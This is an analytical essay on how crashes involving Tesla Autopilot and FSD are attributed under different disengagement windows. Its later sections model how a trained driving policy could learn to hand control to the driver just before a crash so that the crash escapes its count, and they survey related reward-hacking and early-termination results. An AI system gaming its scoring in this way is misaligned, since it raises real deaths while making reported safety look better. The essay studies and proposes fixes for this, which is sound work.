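The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not move to the user while an automated system is driving. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes what can happen when it does. She studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and saw people taking the blame for the behaviour of machines over which they had only limited control. She named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, because the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, adds in a summary of her work that this can happen by accident or by intention.

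Elish discusses the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The disconnection was a legitimate fallback, because the autopilot had lost data it needed. But it left a startled crew, who had misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, about four minutes to work it out. A late handover can put someone in a moral crumple zone even when there is a sound engineering reason for it.

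One argument for holding drivers responsible is that supervision is a stated condition of using a Level 2 system. The driver can brake at any time, and anyone who doesn't want to supervise can drive without the system. In March 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen both the bus and the child, and avoided the crash or made it less severe. A driver who could have acted several seconds earlier had more control than Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests.

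This is a good answer to the claim that the driver is blameless, but a weaker defence of the product. NHTSA found that Autopilot did little to keep drivers involved. The agency also objected to the name, which suggests a car that doesn't need its driver, whereas other makers generally chose words like "assist". A company can't fairly rely on a condition of use that its design encourages people to neglect. The driver may well have been negligent too, and a court may have to divide the blame between driver and company. Deaths can be counted without settling that, as long as the system's use is recorded.

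### Four tests on the Autopilot record

Four questions help to distinguish a defensible late switch-off from gaming, or from a design that merely abandons the driver.

The most practical question is whether the car kept braking after the system disengaged. If it did, the driver lost some help with steering but still had the braking, which mattered most. NHTSA's 2022 notice gives a partial answer for the sixteen crashes. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of them, although the notice doesn't give the order of events or say how much the braking slowed the car. In the others, the car may not have braked at all.

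Autopilot did worse on this test in another group of crashes, where the driver seems to have cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA found 55 of these crashes in its detailed analysis, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Regulation No. 157 rules out a similar outcome at Level 3 by forbidding the car to switch automatically to another continuous driving function when the main system turns off.

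Whether staying engaged would have reduced the harm depends on what the software had detected. NHTSA attributes the severity of many frontal crashes to hazards that Autopilot could not detect or plan a path around, combined with inattentive drivers. If Autopilot has not detected a stopped truck, keeping it on for another second does not slow the car, which hits the truck at 70 miles an hour. If it has detected the truck and can brake fully, that second could bring the speed down to about 52, but emergency braking may do the same with Autopilot off. Staying on therefore helps only in crashes where Autopilot had detected the danger and nothing else was braking. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say how many of the sixteen were like that. Earlier detection would have helped far more, since hard braking stops a car from 70 miles an hour in about four seconds.

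Switching a system off just before a crash improves a company's crash figures only if the company then leaves that crash out. Tesla says it counts any crash in which Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact. The sixteen times between switch-off and impact total less than 16 seconds, so at most three can have been longer than five. At least thirteen of the crashes would therefore fall inside Tesla's window, and switching off half a second before impact would not improve that statistic. Tesla's counting rule is the best public evidence against the accusation of gaming. It is less relevant to what a company says after a single crash, when "Autopilot was not engaged at the time of impact" can be true and still mislead people.

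The remaining test is whether the timing was rewarded, which would show in the design documents or, if the behaviour came from training, in the scoring rule. NHTSA asked Tesla about its system changes and its development and validation methods, so the agency may hold documents that bear on this. Its public file lists several information requests to Tesla and an August 2023 memo about a request to keep responses confidential (NHTSA, 2024). Manufacturers often make such requests to protect trade secrets, so this one is no sign of guilt. But it does mean that outsiders have no document showing that anyone at Tesla chose the timing to lower the count, or that anyone checked whether drivers could use the time it left them.

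## How many seconds before impact still count

Tesla's five-second window would include at least thirteen of NHTSA's sixteen crashes, but NHTSA's window is 30 seconds. The choice of window determines whether some crashes are attributed to the system or to the driver, even when the car is the same.

### Three rules

The narrowest rule counts a crash only if the system was on at the moment of impact, a window of zero seconds. Coders for NHTSA's national crash sample apply something like it when they record the level of automation engaged at the time of the crash. A company does too when it tells reporters its system was off at impact. The rule's one real advantage is that the crashes and the miles cover exactly the same driving. But if the system turns off even just before impact, the crash isn't counted.

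Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety data that supports its application for European approval of FSD, counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system "was active at any point within five seconds leading up to a collision event". Tesla explains that drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control, and that the rule also captures cases where the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact". Tesla's 2020 impact report already counted any crash in which Autopilot had switched off within five seconds before impact, and presented this as a way of keeping its statistics conservative. The rule is conservative compared with counting only crashes in which the system was active at impact, but not compared with a thirty-second window.

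NHTSA's order applies if the system was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended. NHTSA (2021) gave the same figure in December of that year. The 2025 amendment relaxed several other requirements but kept the 30-second window.

NHTSA and Tesla use their windows for different purposes. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency uses the reports to look for possible defects and identify crashes that need follow-up. A long window suits this purpose because reading an irrelevant report only takes an investigator some time, whereas a missing report may hide a defect. Tesla uses its window to calculate a collision rate, in which an irrelevant crash counts as much as a relevant one.

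People also use these windows for other purposes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation, uses the 30-second rule to select Level 4 and 5 crashes for descriptive statistics that are explicitly not meant to support safety claims. Tesla reports that it and the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, spent several months auditing Tesla's collision data and checked which type of driving each collision belonged to. A European regulator has therefore worked with figures built on the five-second rule, but this doesn't mean it endorsed the rule.

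On its public data page, NHTSA says it sorts crashes by the system reported to be engaged "at the time of the incident". A reader could easily take that to mean the system was on at impact, when it may have disengaged 25 seconds earlier.

The two windows are also measured from different moments. NHTSA counts its 30 seconds back from the first physical impact. Tesla counts its five back from a "collision event", which it defines by a federal standard as the moment when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. Suppose a driver takes control, switching the system off, two seconds before the car starts to scrape along a guardrail. Four seconds after the scrape begins, the car hits a bridge pillar and the airbags fire. Measured from the first contact, the system went off two seconds before the crash.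 But if the scrape was too gentle to count as a collision event, the system went off six seconds before the collision by Tesla's definition, and the crash falls outside Tesla's window.

### Four crashes under each rule

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles an hour in each of four crashes. Each crash is serious enough to report, and the maker knows about it. The crashes differ only in when the system switched off.

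| System off before impact | Distance covered since | On at impact (0 s) | Tesla (5 s) | SGO (30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 80 feet | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 s | 410 feet | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 s | 1,230 feet | No | No | Yes |
| 40 s | 4,110 feet | No | No | No |
| **Crashes counted** | | **0** | **2** | **3** |

The same four crashes produce a count of zero, two or three depending on the rule, and none of the rules takes the cause into account. In the 12-second crash, the system may have disengaged at the start of some roadworks, leaving control to a driver who never worked out what was happening around him. Or he may have taken over calmly, then picked up his phone and drifted into a barrier. Either way, NHTSA's order covers the crash and Tesla's rule excludes it.

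A crash 40 seconds after the system switches off falls outside every time window, even if the driver was unready to take over because they had barely steered for an hour. The exception is a crash where the driver had since tried to switch the system back on, because the order also counts failed attempts.

### What the accidental overrides show

Data on the actual time between switch-off and crash are scarce, but NHTSA published some for the accidental steering overrides. Of the 55 crashes in its detailed analysis, 43 came less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA calls this "almost all", though it is 78 percent. The document does not give the timing of the other 12.

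A zero-second rule would exclude all 55 crashes. When they happened, only cruise control was still on, which alone is a Level 1 system, so Autopilot was formally off.

A five-second window would count the 43 crashes, if it is measured from the same impact NHTSA used. A 30-second window would count between 43 and 55. The other 12 could have happened six seconds after the override or 40, and NHTSA may not have been able to time some of them. But a car that nobody is steering soon leaves its lane, so probably few of the 12 happened more than 30 seconds after the override.

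Intervals are likely also short in the 53 crashes NHTSA found in which a car using Autosteer lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road. NHTSA notes that these cars generally left the lane almost immediately after losing lane centring. A five-second window is probably long enough for such crashes, but it is more likely to miss one in which the driver takes over and drives for a while before getting into trouble.

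NHTSA's data are poorly suited to counting crashes of that last kind. A supplemental analysis found another 56 accidental overrides, but the agency gathered those crashes through the SGO, which covers a crash only if the system was engaged within 30 seconds before impact. If NHTSA published every interval, researchers could count how many of the 56 a shorter window would miss, but not how many crashes happen more than 30 seconds after a switch-off.

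### The case against five seconds

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the five-second window an intentional choice that excludes some crashes. He argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so a longer window would probably reveal more crashes that FSD contributed to.

The strength of this argument depends on who switched the system off. A driver who ends FSD by grabbing the wheel has already noticed something and responded. Most of his reaction time came before the switch-off, so the window has to cover only his attempt to avoid the crash, which in an emergency is usually over within a few seconds. Tesla's stated reason for the five seconds doesn't account for this either, since such a driver has already taken control.

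If the software switches off without warning, the driver's reaction time starts at the switch-off and all of it falls inside the window. Koopman's argument is much stronger in this case. Zhang and colleagues found an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, well below five seconds, but an average is little guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

A letter that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent to NHTSA in June makes a weaker case (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They object to Tesla's five-second window because dangerous behaviour by the system "can force a driver to disengage moments before a collision". That's true, and it's a good reason to reject the zero-second rule, but a five-second window includes those last moments. To show that five seconds is too short, the senators would need crashes in which the system was disengaged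 between five and thirty seconds before impact. They did ask NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's window and what it had concluded.

Tesla's published figures allow a rough test of how much the gap could matter. Between January and October 2025, Tesla counted 142 major collisions (where an airbag or similar restraint fired) in 1.206 billion highway miles on FSD. It counted 2,430 in 11.409 billion highway miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. FSD's rate per mile was about 45 percent lower.

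A collision six seconds after FSD turns off presumably counts as manual, so a longer window would move it from the manual total to FSD's. Among the accidental overrides, 43 crashes happened within five seconds and another 12, or 28 percent as many, have no published time. If a 30-second window added the same proportion to FSD's 142 collisions, about 40 would move from the manual total to FSD's, and FSD's rate would be 28 percent lower than the manual rate instead of 45 percent lower.

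To make the two rates equal, about 104 collisions would have to be reclassified as FSD collisions, nearly three-quarters as many as Tesla now counts for FSD. The 28 percent is only an illustration. It comes from an older system and one type of crash, and the true figure could be far smaller or larger. But it suggests that the window could substantially change the size of Tesla's claimed advantage without removing it. Tesla could calculate the true figure, since it must already know when FSD switched off to apply its five-second rule.

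### Crashes in the tail

That calculation is slightly biased against FSD because it moves collisions into the FSD total without moving the miles driven in the same window. Any window longer than zero has this problem. Suppose a woman switches her system off as she leaves the highway, drives normally for 20 seconds and runs a red light while looking for her turn. NHTSA's order covers the crash, but the system's mileage doesn't include the distance she drove herself.

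The size of the error depends on how long the system usually stays on. If *L* is the average length of an engaged stretch, *w* is the length of the window and *r* is the risk per minute in the tail divided by the risk per minute with the system on, then

reported rate ÷ rate while engaged = 1 + *r* × *w* ÷ *L*

This assumes that the driver keeps driving for at least the length of the window each time. With 10 engaged minutes followed by a 30-second tail, *w* ÷ *L* is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percent. The reported rate is 5 percent too high if the tail is as risky per minute as the engaged driving, and 15 percent too high if it is three times as risky.

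| Average engaged stretch | 5 s window, equal risk | 5 s window, triple risk | 30 s window, equal risk | 30 s window, triple risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4% | 13% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 0.8% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% |
| 60 minutes | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

On a long highway drive the mismatch hardly matters, even with a 30-second window. In a city, where the driver may take over every couple of minutes, it can hide a real difference between two systems. It can also create a false improvement. If an update doubles the average stretch of automated driving from two minutes to four, the excess at equal risk falls from 25 percent to about 13, even if the system drives no more safely while it is on. The maker would be rewarded for a counting artefact, although the longer stretches may be a sensible change in themselves.

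Calling it "too high" assumes that the driver is responsible for any crash in the tail. With a tail three times as risky, we would expect 5 of the 15 percentage points even if driving were no more dangerous after the switch-off than before it. The other 10 come from the extra risk. The system may well be responsible for some of that, if it left the driver inattentive or handed over at a bad moment. Road conditions may also account for some of it, because people take over at roadworks, in heavy rain and at awkward junctions, where anyone is more likely to crash. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare these drivers with others who reached the same spot in the same conditions after driving manually all the way.

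The arithmetical part of the error is easier to fix. Including the 30-second tail in the exposure, as well as in the crash count, gives the example 10.5 minutes of driving. If the risk in the tail equals the risk with the system on, the excess disappears. If it is three times as high, the combined rate is still about 10 percent above the rate with the system on, but it is now a true average for driving with the system on or just off. NHTSA can't make this correction from its own reports because the order doesn't collect mileage, but a company that logs every switch-off can.

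### Choosing a length

The window should last at least until a driver who has just taken over is driving as well as one who was driving all along. Companies could measure this by plotting the crash rate against the number of seconds since the switch-off and finding where it falls back to the ordinary manual rate for similar roads. Crashes are rare, so they might have to use hard braking instead. If the curve levels off after eight seconds, a five-second window is too short and a thirty-second window is longer than drivers need. The curve will probably level off later for a Level 3 driver who was reading than for a Level 2 driver who was watching the road.

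The window also has to start before a system can detect that a crash is coming. A system that recognises a stopped truck 200 metres ahead at 70 miles an hour has more than six seconds before impact, so it could switch off at once and the crash would fall outside a five-second window. In more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. Those figures give no evidence that Autopilot handed over early to avoid being counted, but a five-second window offers less protection as systems detect hazards from further away. If training penalises only the crashes inside the window, it will favour handing over just before the window opens.

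At that speed, a car travels more than 900 metres in thirty seconds, which is farther than it can usually detect a stopped vehicle. But a thirty-second window would not stop a system from handing over to the driver early when a map or weather forecast shows trouble ahead.

Whatever the length of the window, investigators have to be able to check whether the system was on. Event data recorders in American cars have traditionally kept about five seconds of driving data from before a crash, which covers Tesla's five-second window but not NHTSA's 30-second one. For the rest of the 30 seconds, investigators need the manufacturer's logs or the driver's memory.

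A 2026 proposal for the UN's rules on these recorders would keep some information from much longer before a crash. As listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it would store a driver-assistance system's warnings about the driver's attention from the last 240 seconds before a collision, and separate drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds. A crash shouldn't be attributed to the system just because a warning falls within these recording periods. A drowsiness warning nine minutes earlier, for example, is useful evidence only about the driver. A stored warning from the assistance system would show that it was on at that moment, but it could also have been on for four minutes without giving one.

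Another UN proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among changes to the rules for Level 2 systems, would require manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences involving driver assistance to the approval authorities. Regulators who adopt such a requirement have to decide how recently the system must have been on for an occurrence to count. It would help if they collected the number of seconds since the system was last on, not only whether it was on within the limit.

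With those times, companies and regulators could publish the count at zero, five and thirty seconds, and at a longer interval such as sixty, each with the matching mileage, instead of settling on a single window. The figures below are invented, for two systems with the same mileage and pattern of use.

| Window | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 | 20 |
| 5 s | 80 | 80 |
| 30 s | 84 | 130 |
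| 60 s | 88 | 136 |

Under Tesla's five-second rule, the two systems have identical records. But System B has 50 crashes between five and thirty seconds after the switch-off, and System A has four. B's drivers may need longer to recover, or B may hand over in harder places. Either way, crashes should become gradually less frequent with time after the switch-off. If most of the 50 came at six or seven seconds and hardly any came at four, it would be more likely that a person or a training process had adjusted the handover timing to the rule.

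## How a trained driving policy could learn to hand over crashes it cannot avoid

Reinforcement learning is one kind of training that could make crashes cluster just outside an attribution window. A program called a policy chooses an action at every moment, such as how hard to brake or steer, and a reward function turns the results into a score. The policy usually starts by driving almost at random in a simulator. After each batch of drives, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. The policy can learn without being shown how to drive, so its behavior depends heavily on which results the reward function scores highly.

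Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score through behaviour its designers didn't want. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case involving a popular reward function for simulated driving, which rewarded the car at each moment for travelling at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a waiting car was rewarded with no risk of a collision. Lights in the simulator were often red and only briefly green, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through a green light and wait for the next red one. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

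Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, complain that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed function. Similarly, if a driving policy's reward function doesn't penalise crashes after a handover, the policy needs no notion of blame to learn to hand over crashes it can't avoid.

### A model of the decision

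Suppose a policy has an extra action that switches it off and leaves the driver in charge. In a critical situation, where someone may soon die, the probability of a death is *s* if the system stays engaged and *h*(*t*) if it hands over *t* seconds before impact. Normally *h*(*t*) falls as *t* grows because, as *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) explains, the timing of a takeover request determines how much time the driver has. The training objective penalizes the policy for a death only if the system was engaged within *w* seconds of impact.

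| Choice | Real probability of death | Probability charged |
|---|---|---|
| Stay engaged | *s* | *s* |
| Hand over inside the window (*t* ≤ *w*) | *h*(*t*) | *h*(*t*) |
| Hand over before the window opens (*t* > *w*) | *h*(*t*) | 0 |

Handing over makes a death less likely only if *h*(*t*) is below *s*. Inside the window, the objective favours a handover only in that case. Before the window opens, it favours a handover whatever *h*(*t*) is, even if the driver is asleep and almost certain to crash.

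Now take 1,000 such situations with *s* = 0.10, so that 100 people die if the system always stays on. The probabilities are invented.

With a window of zero seconds, the policy can hand over one second before impact every time. If *h* is 0.15 at one second, actual deaths rise from 100 to 150 and counted deaths fall from 100 to 0.

With a five-second window, a handover keeps deaths out of the count only if the policy detects the danger more than five seconds ahead. Suppose it can do so in 200 of the 1,000 situations, and *h* at that point is 0.14. It hands over in those 200 and 28 people die, none of whom the objective counts. In the other 800, a late handover would fall inside the window and add 0.15 expected deaths per situation to the count, compared with 0.10 if the policy stays on. It therefore stays on, and 80 people die. The count is 80 and the real total is 108.

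With a 30-second window, suppose the policy can foresee only 1 percent of the 1,000 situations early enough. It stays on in 990 of them, which leads to 99 deaths, and hands over in the other ten, which leads to about one more.

| Window | Situations handed over | Counted deaths | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy always stays on | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 s | 1,000 | 0 | 150 |
| 5 s | 200 | 80 | 108 |
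| 30 s | 10 | 99 | about 100 |

For *N* situations, of which the policy can foresee a share *f* before the window opens,

counted deaths = *N* × (1 − *f*) × *s*

real deaths = *N* × [(1 − *f*) × *s* + *f* × *h*]

The length of the window affects the result mainly through *f*. If better maps and sensors raised the foreseeable share at 30 seconds from 1 percent to 10 percent, and *h* were still 0.14, the count would fall to 90 while the real total would rise to 104.

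The model so far gives the policy no reason to drive. If it is penalized only for deaths that occur while it is engaged, its best strategy is to switch off at the slightest doubt, or never to switch on. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a similar result in simulation, where driving policies that were penalized for collisions but not rewarded for progress ended up barely moving.

Developers therefore add a reward for driving. A common one, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is a small bonus for every time step without a collision. If the policy earned this bonus only while engaged, it would earn the most by handing over as late as it could without entering the window. A policy that predicted a crash twelve seconds away would keep driving until about six seconds remained, leaving the driver half as much time to respond. Crashes would then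 cluster just beyond the five-second limit.

### Why a fixed penalty per handover fails

Penalizing the policy for every handover would not stop it from handing over the deadliest situations. Let the penalty be *c*, on a scale where one death is penalized by 1. The policy receives an average penalty of *s* if it stays engaged and a penalty of *c* if it hands over before the window opens. It therefore hands over whenever *s* is greater than *c* and keeps only the milder situations.

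Suppose the 1,000 situations fall into three groups. The average risk with the system on is still 0.10, and a handover still raises each risk by half.

| Situations | Risk of death if engaged | Deaths if engaged | Deaths if handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.02 | 14 | 21 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 26 | 39 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 90 |

With a window of zero seconds, so that every handover escapes the count, different penalties give these results:

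| Penalty per handover | Handovers | Counted deaths | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 14 | 143 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 40 | 130 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.20 cuts handovers by 90 percent, which would look like a large improvement in handovers per mile. But the 100 remaining handovers occur in situations that would have caused 60 of the 100 deaths if the system had stayed on. With the handovers, those situations cause 90 deaths.

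A penalty of 0.70 stops the harmful handovers, but also the useful ones. Suppose that in another 100 situations the risk is 0.60 with the system on and 0.20 with an alert driver in charge. Handing over would save 40 lives, but the policy stays engaged because 0.60 is less than 0.70.

The right decision depends on whether *s* is greater than *h*, but the policy compares *s* with *c*. It decides correctly when *s* is above both *h* and *c* or below both. No single value of *c* can guarantee that, because *h* varies with the road, the driver and the time left.

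### What the argument needs

The model applies only if training can change when the system disengages. It doesn't apply if engineers have set a fixed rule, such as disengaging when a camera fails. But a policy that can't switch itself off could still learn to swerve or brake in a way that makes the driver grab the wheel, if crashes after a takeover don't count in its score.

The objective also has to depend on whether the system is engaged, which could easily happen by accident. It is convenient to end a simulated drive at handover, because the software under test is no longer driving, but then nothing that happens to the car afterwards can lower the score.

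A small mistake in a reward function could teach a policy to hand over just before a crash. The function that Jaeger and colleagues designed to replace the flawed one rewards the car for completing its route. A collision ends the drive and subtracts an extra point, while most other ways of ending the drive carry no extra penalty. Their policy controls only the steering, throttle and brake, so it can't hand over. But suppose a developer added a handover action that ended the drive without an extra penalty. A policy facing a certain collision would lose the reward for the rest of the route either way, but it would avoid the one-point penalty by handing over first.

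Finally, the policy needs enough foresight to act before the window opens. Any pattern in the camera image that tends to come before a crash is enough, provided the policy can learn to associate it with a worse score, so the policy doesn't need to predict the crash explicitly.

### Choosing releases by the count

A company could get the same result without reinforcement learning. Suppose it tests two versions of its software in the 1,000 situations. Version A always stays on. Version B is slightly more cautious and switches off when its confidence falls below a threshold, which happens to make it hand over 200 of the situations six seconds before impact. Under a five-second rule, Version A has 100 counted deaths and Version B has 80. If the company releases Version B because of its lower count, eight more people die than would have died with Version A.

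The company can choose Version B without knowing why it scored better. If the next candidates are all variations on Version B, the company may pick the one that hands over even more often. Engineers who tune the threshold directly, keeping the setting that gives the fewest crashes with the system engaged, would also make handovers more frequent.

Selecting among releases has a weaker effect than training, which may make thousands of small adjustments, and is more affected by chance. If deaths vary as rare, independent events usually do, Version B would have the lower count more than nine times in ten with expected counts of 80 and 100, but only about two times in three with 8 and 10. Companies are more likely to compare crashes or simulated results, which are more plentiful and so make the selection more reliable.

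Developers also revise reward functions by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed rewards for driving, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the policy drove satisfactorily. This can catch an obvious loophole. But if developers judge driving partly by how few crashes happen while the system is engaged, their revisions can introduce the handover problem into a reward function that didn't have it.

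### Programs that learn to stop early

Handing over early resembles a better-studied behaviour, in which an agent ends its task to avoid further penalties. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows mathematically that an idealised agent will seek termination if its rewards are all negative and avoid it if they are all positive. A driving score that consists only of penalties is an all-negative reward.

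Much simpler systems behave this way too. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines the task of balancing a simulated pendulum upright, where the episode ends if the pendulum strays too far. When the optimiser was minimising penalties, the early ending created a false solution in which the pendulum moved towards the limit and so avoided further penalties.

Whether this does harm depends on what can end the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares reward functions for agents that learn by imitation. Negative rewards worked well when only completing the task could end the episode, because agents could end it sooner only by completing the task sooner. In the GoToDoor task, which could end in other ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes and succeeded less often than agents with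 neutral rewards. A critical situation on the road is more like GoToDoor, because the system's part in it can end with a handover as well as with the car reaching safety.

More recently, *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate software screens by clicking. The agents could also declare the task complete, and most of the reward depended on the last step. Early in training, episodes became much shorter while the reward climbed rapidly, because the agents had learned to stop prematurely. The developers then largely restricted them to clicking, and episode length stayed stable while the reward rose more gradually. The equivalent for a car would be to remove the policy's ability to disengage, which would also prevent any handovers that would have helped.

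*DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this bias. An agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a third, which ends the episode. In one version every step earns a point, and in the other every step loses one. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well when steps lose points and badly when they earn them, so a good result in only one version means little. A similar test for a driving policy would use two simulated drivers, one who always does better than the system in a crisis and one who always does worse. If the policy has the information to tell them apart but hands over to both equally often, it is not responding to the harm.

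Punishing every intervention can cause the opposite problem. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lander with a supervisor who triggered an emergency stop if it came down too fast near the ground. When an existing method trained the lander only to avoid these stops, it learned to stay away from the ground altogether. It did land when trained with their own method, which also pulled the policy towards its earlier behaviour, which contained some information about the task. A heavy penalty on handovers might likewise teach a car to avoid them in some odd way, such as suppressing an alert that would have led the driver to take over.

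Training can also remove a useful behaviour because nothing in the reward supports it. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) concerns language agents that can start using a tool, such as a calculator, while the user is still speaking. An early version of the reward did not reward starting early on one type of question. During training, the agent's accuracy rose, but the share of those questions on which it started early fell from 100 percent to 21 percent. When the developers added a bonus for starting early and retrained the agent, the share recovered to 61 percent with no loss of overall accuracy. If a driving objective stops scoring at the handover, it does not reward a clear alert or continued braking either, so training could remove them too. The partial recovery also suggests that repairing an objective may not restore everything that training has removed.

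### Blame in driving benchmarks

Driving researchers already use objectives that leave out some collisions based on who caused them. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes how the nuPlan benchmark penalises a collision only if the tested car could be responsible, for example because it hit a stopped vehicle or a vehicle in front. This is because some simulated vehicles replay recorded journeys and can't react, so one may hit the tested car from behind where a real driver would have braked.

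*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adopts similar rules. The tested car is not at fault if it is stationary at the moment of contact, unless the collision involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. This resembles a rule that depends on whether the automated system was on at impact. A policy that can't avoid being hit could escape the penalty by stopping in a live traffic lane just before contact, although this loophole has not been observed. Stopping will often reduce the harm, but it may not in front of a fast-moving lorry.

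The effect on a score can be large. NAVSIM, another benchmark, multiplies a car's marks for progress, safe distance and comfort by a collision term, and *FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*) ÷ 12

*NC* is the collision term, which covers only collisions the tested car is responsible for, and *DAC* records whether the car stayed on the drivable area. *EP* measures progress, *TTC* records whether the time to collision with other vehicles stayed above a limit, and *C* measures comfort. Suppose the tested car has a collision, so *TTC* is 0, but gets full marks for *DAC*, *EP* and *C*. If another vehicle is responsible under the benchmark's rules, the score is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. If the tested car is responsible, *NC* can reduce the score to 0.

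*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the score from NAVSIM's second version directly as a training reward in one of its comparison methods. A rule about blame that was used to evaluate finished policies is therefore now used to train new ones. But these policies have no driver to hand over to, so we can't tell from them whether training would produce the handover described here.

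Researchers have also published reward functions with more basic mistakes. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stayed parked with one that crashed halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could test scored the crash higher. All nine scored setting off above staying parked, even for a car that drove only as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Those functions date from 2021 or earlier and were for research, but capable teams wrote them, so a subtler error about handovers could also go unnoticed.

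The case for taking this risk seriously rests on the arithmetic and on related behaviour in simulators, not on evidence that a car on the road has learned to hand over its crashes. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the research they reviewed, and suspected that trial and error had removed them. NHTSA's findings on Autopilot don't establish whether training contributed to its late disengagements.

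### Learning when to defer

In another line of research, called learning to defer, a program either answers a question itself or hands it over to a human expert, and its training takes the outcome into account either way. The training objective in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) counts the program's own error when it answers and the loss from the expert's decision when it defers. Handing over a hard case therefore does not reduce the expected loss if the expert is just as likely to get it wrong.

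*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a general form for the cost of deferring:

cost = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β

Here α is the weight on the expert's mistakes and β is a fixed penalty for using the expert. For the car, a death takes the place of a wrong answer, and the expected penalty for a handover is α*h* + β. If α is 1, the policy hands over only when *s* is greater than *h* + β, so a small β discourages needless handovers while still counting deaths that follow a handover. If α is 0, only β is left, which is the fixed penalty that failed above.

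The expert's performance also depends on the information the program passes on with the case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the program chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, and incurs a penalty for each. The same information may correct one person's mistake but do little for another. A car can similarly choose among alerts, since a plain chime may be enough for a driver watching the road but not for one looking at a phone.

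*Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to simulated driving. The road had three lanes, and each trip lasted ten steps. The penalty was 2 points for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting a car, regardless of who was in control. Using the human could add a further penalty, as could each switch. The machine had trained on roads without traffic and drove almost perfectly there. The simulated human misjudged hazards to some extent but was generally more reliable than the machine in heavy traffic.

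The algorithm learned to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and to switch to the human as traffic increased. With both fees set to zero, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. The result depends on penalizing collisions under human control. If collisions had lost points only while the machine was driving, and both fees had been zero, the best-scoring policy would have been to keep the human in control all the time, however badly the human drove.

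Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assumed in their experiment that the human drives just as well immediately after a switch as at any other time, and acknowledged that real people often don't. This simplification matters a great deal for handovers, because a simulated driver who takes over one step before a collision responds without delay and as capably as one who has been driving all along.

### Repairing the objective

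The most direct fix is to penalize the policy for every death, whoever is in control when it happens. The penalty for a handover is then *h*(*t*), however long before impact it happens, and the policy hands over only if that is less than *s*. In the five-second example, *h* is 0.14 for the 200 foreseeable situations, so the policy stays on and the real total returns to 100.

The policy can do better still if it has information about the driver. Suppose the average of 0.14 comes from two equal groups. In 100 of the situations the driver is watching the road and *h* is 0.06, and in the other 100 the driver is distracted and *h* is 0.22. With a working cabin camera, the policy can hand over to the attentive drivers and keep the system on for the rest. Six people die after handovers and 90 with the system on, so the total falls to 96.

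However, this repair depends on how accurately the simulator models human drivers. If the simulated drivers respond faster than real ones, the simulator might give an *h* of 0.08 instead of 0.14, and the policy would hand over all 200 situations.

| Objective and information | Handovers | Deaths charged in training | Real deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second window | 200 | 80 | 108 |
| Every death, driver's attention unknown | 0 | 100 | 100 |
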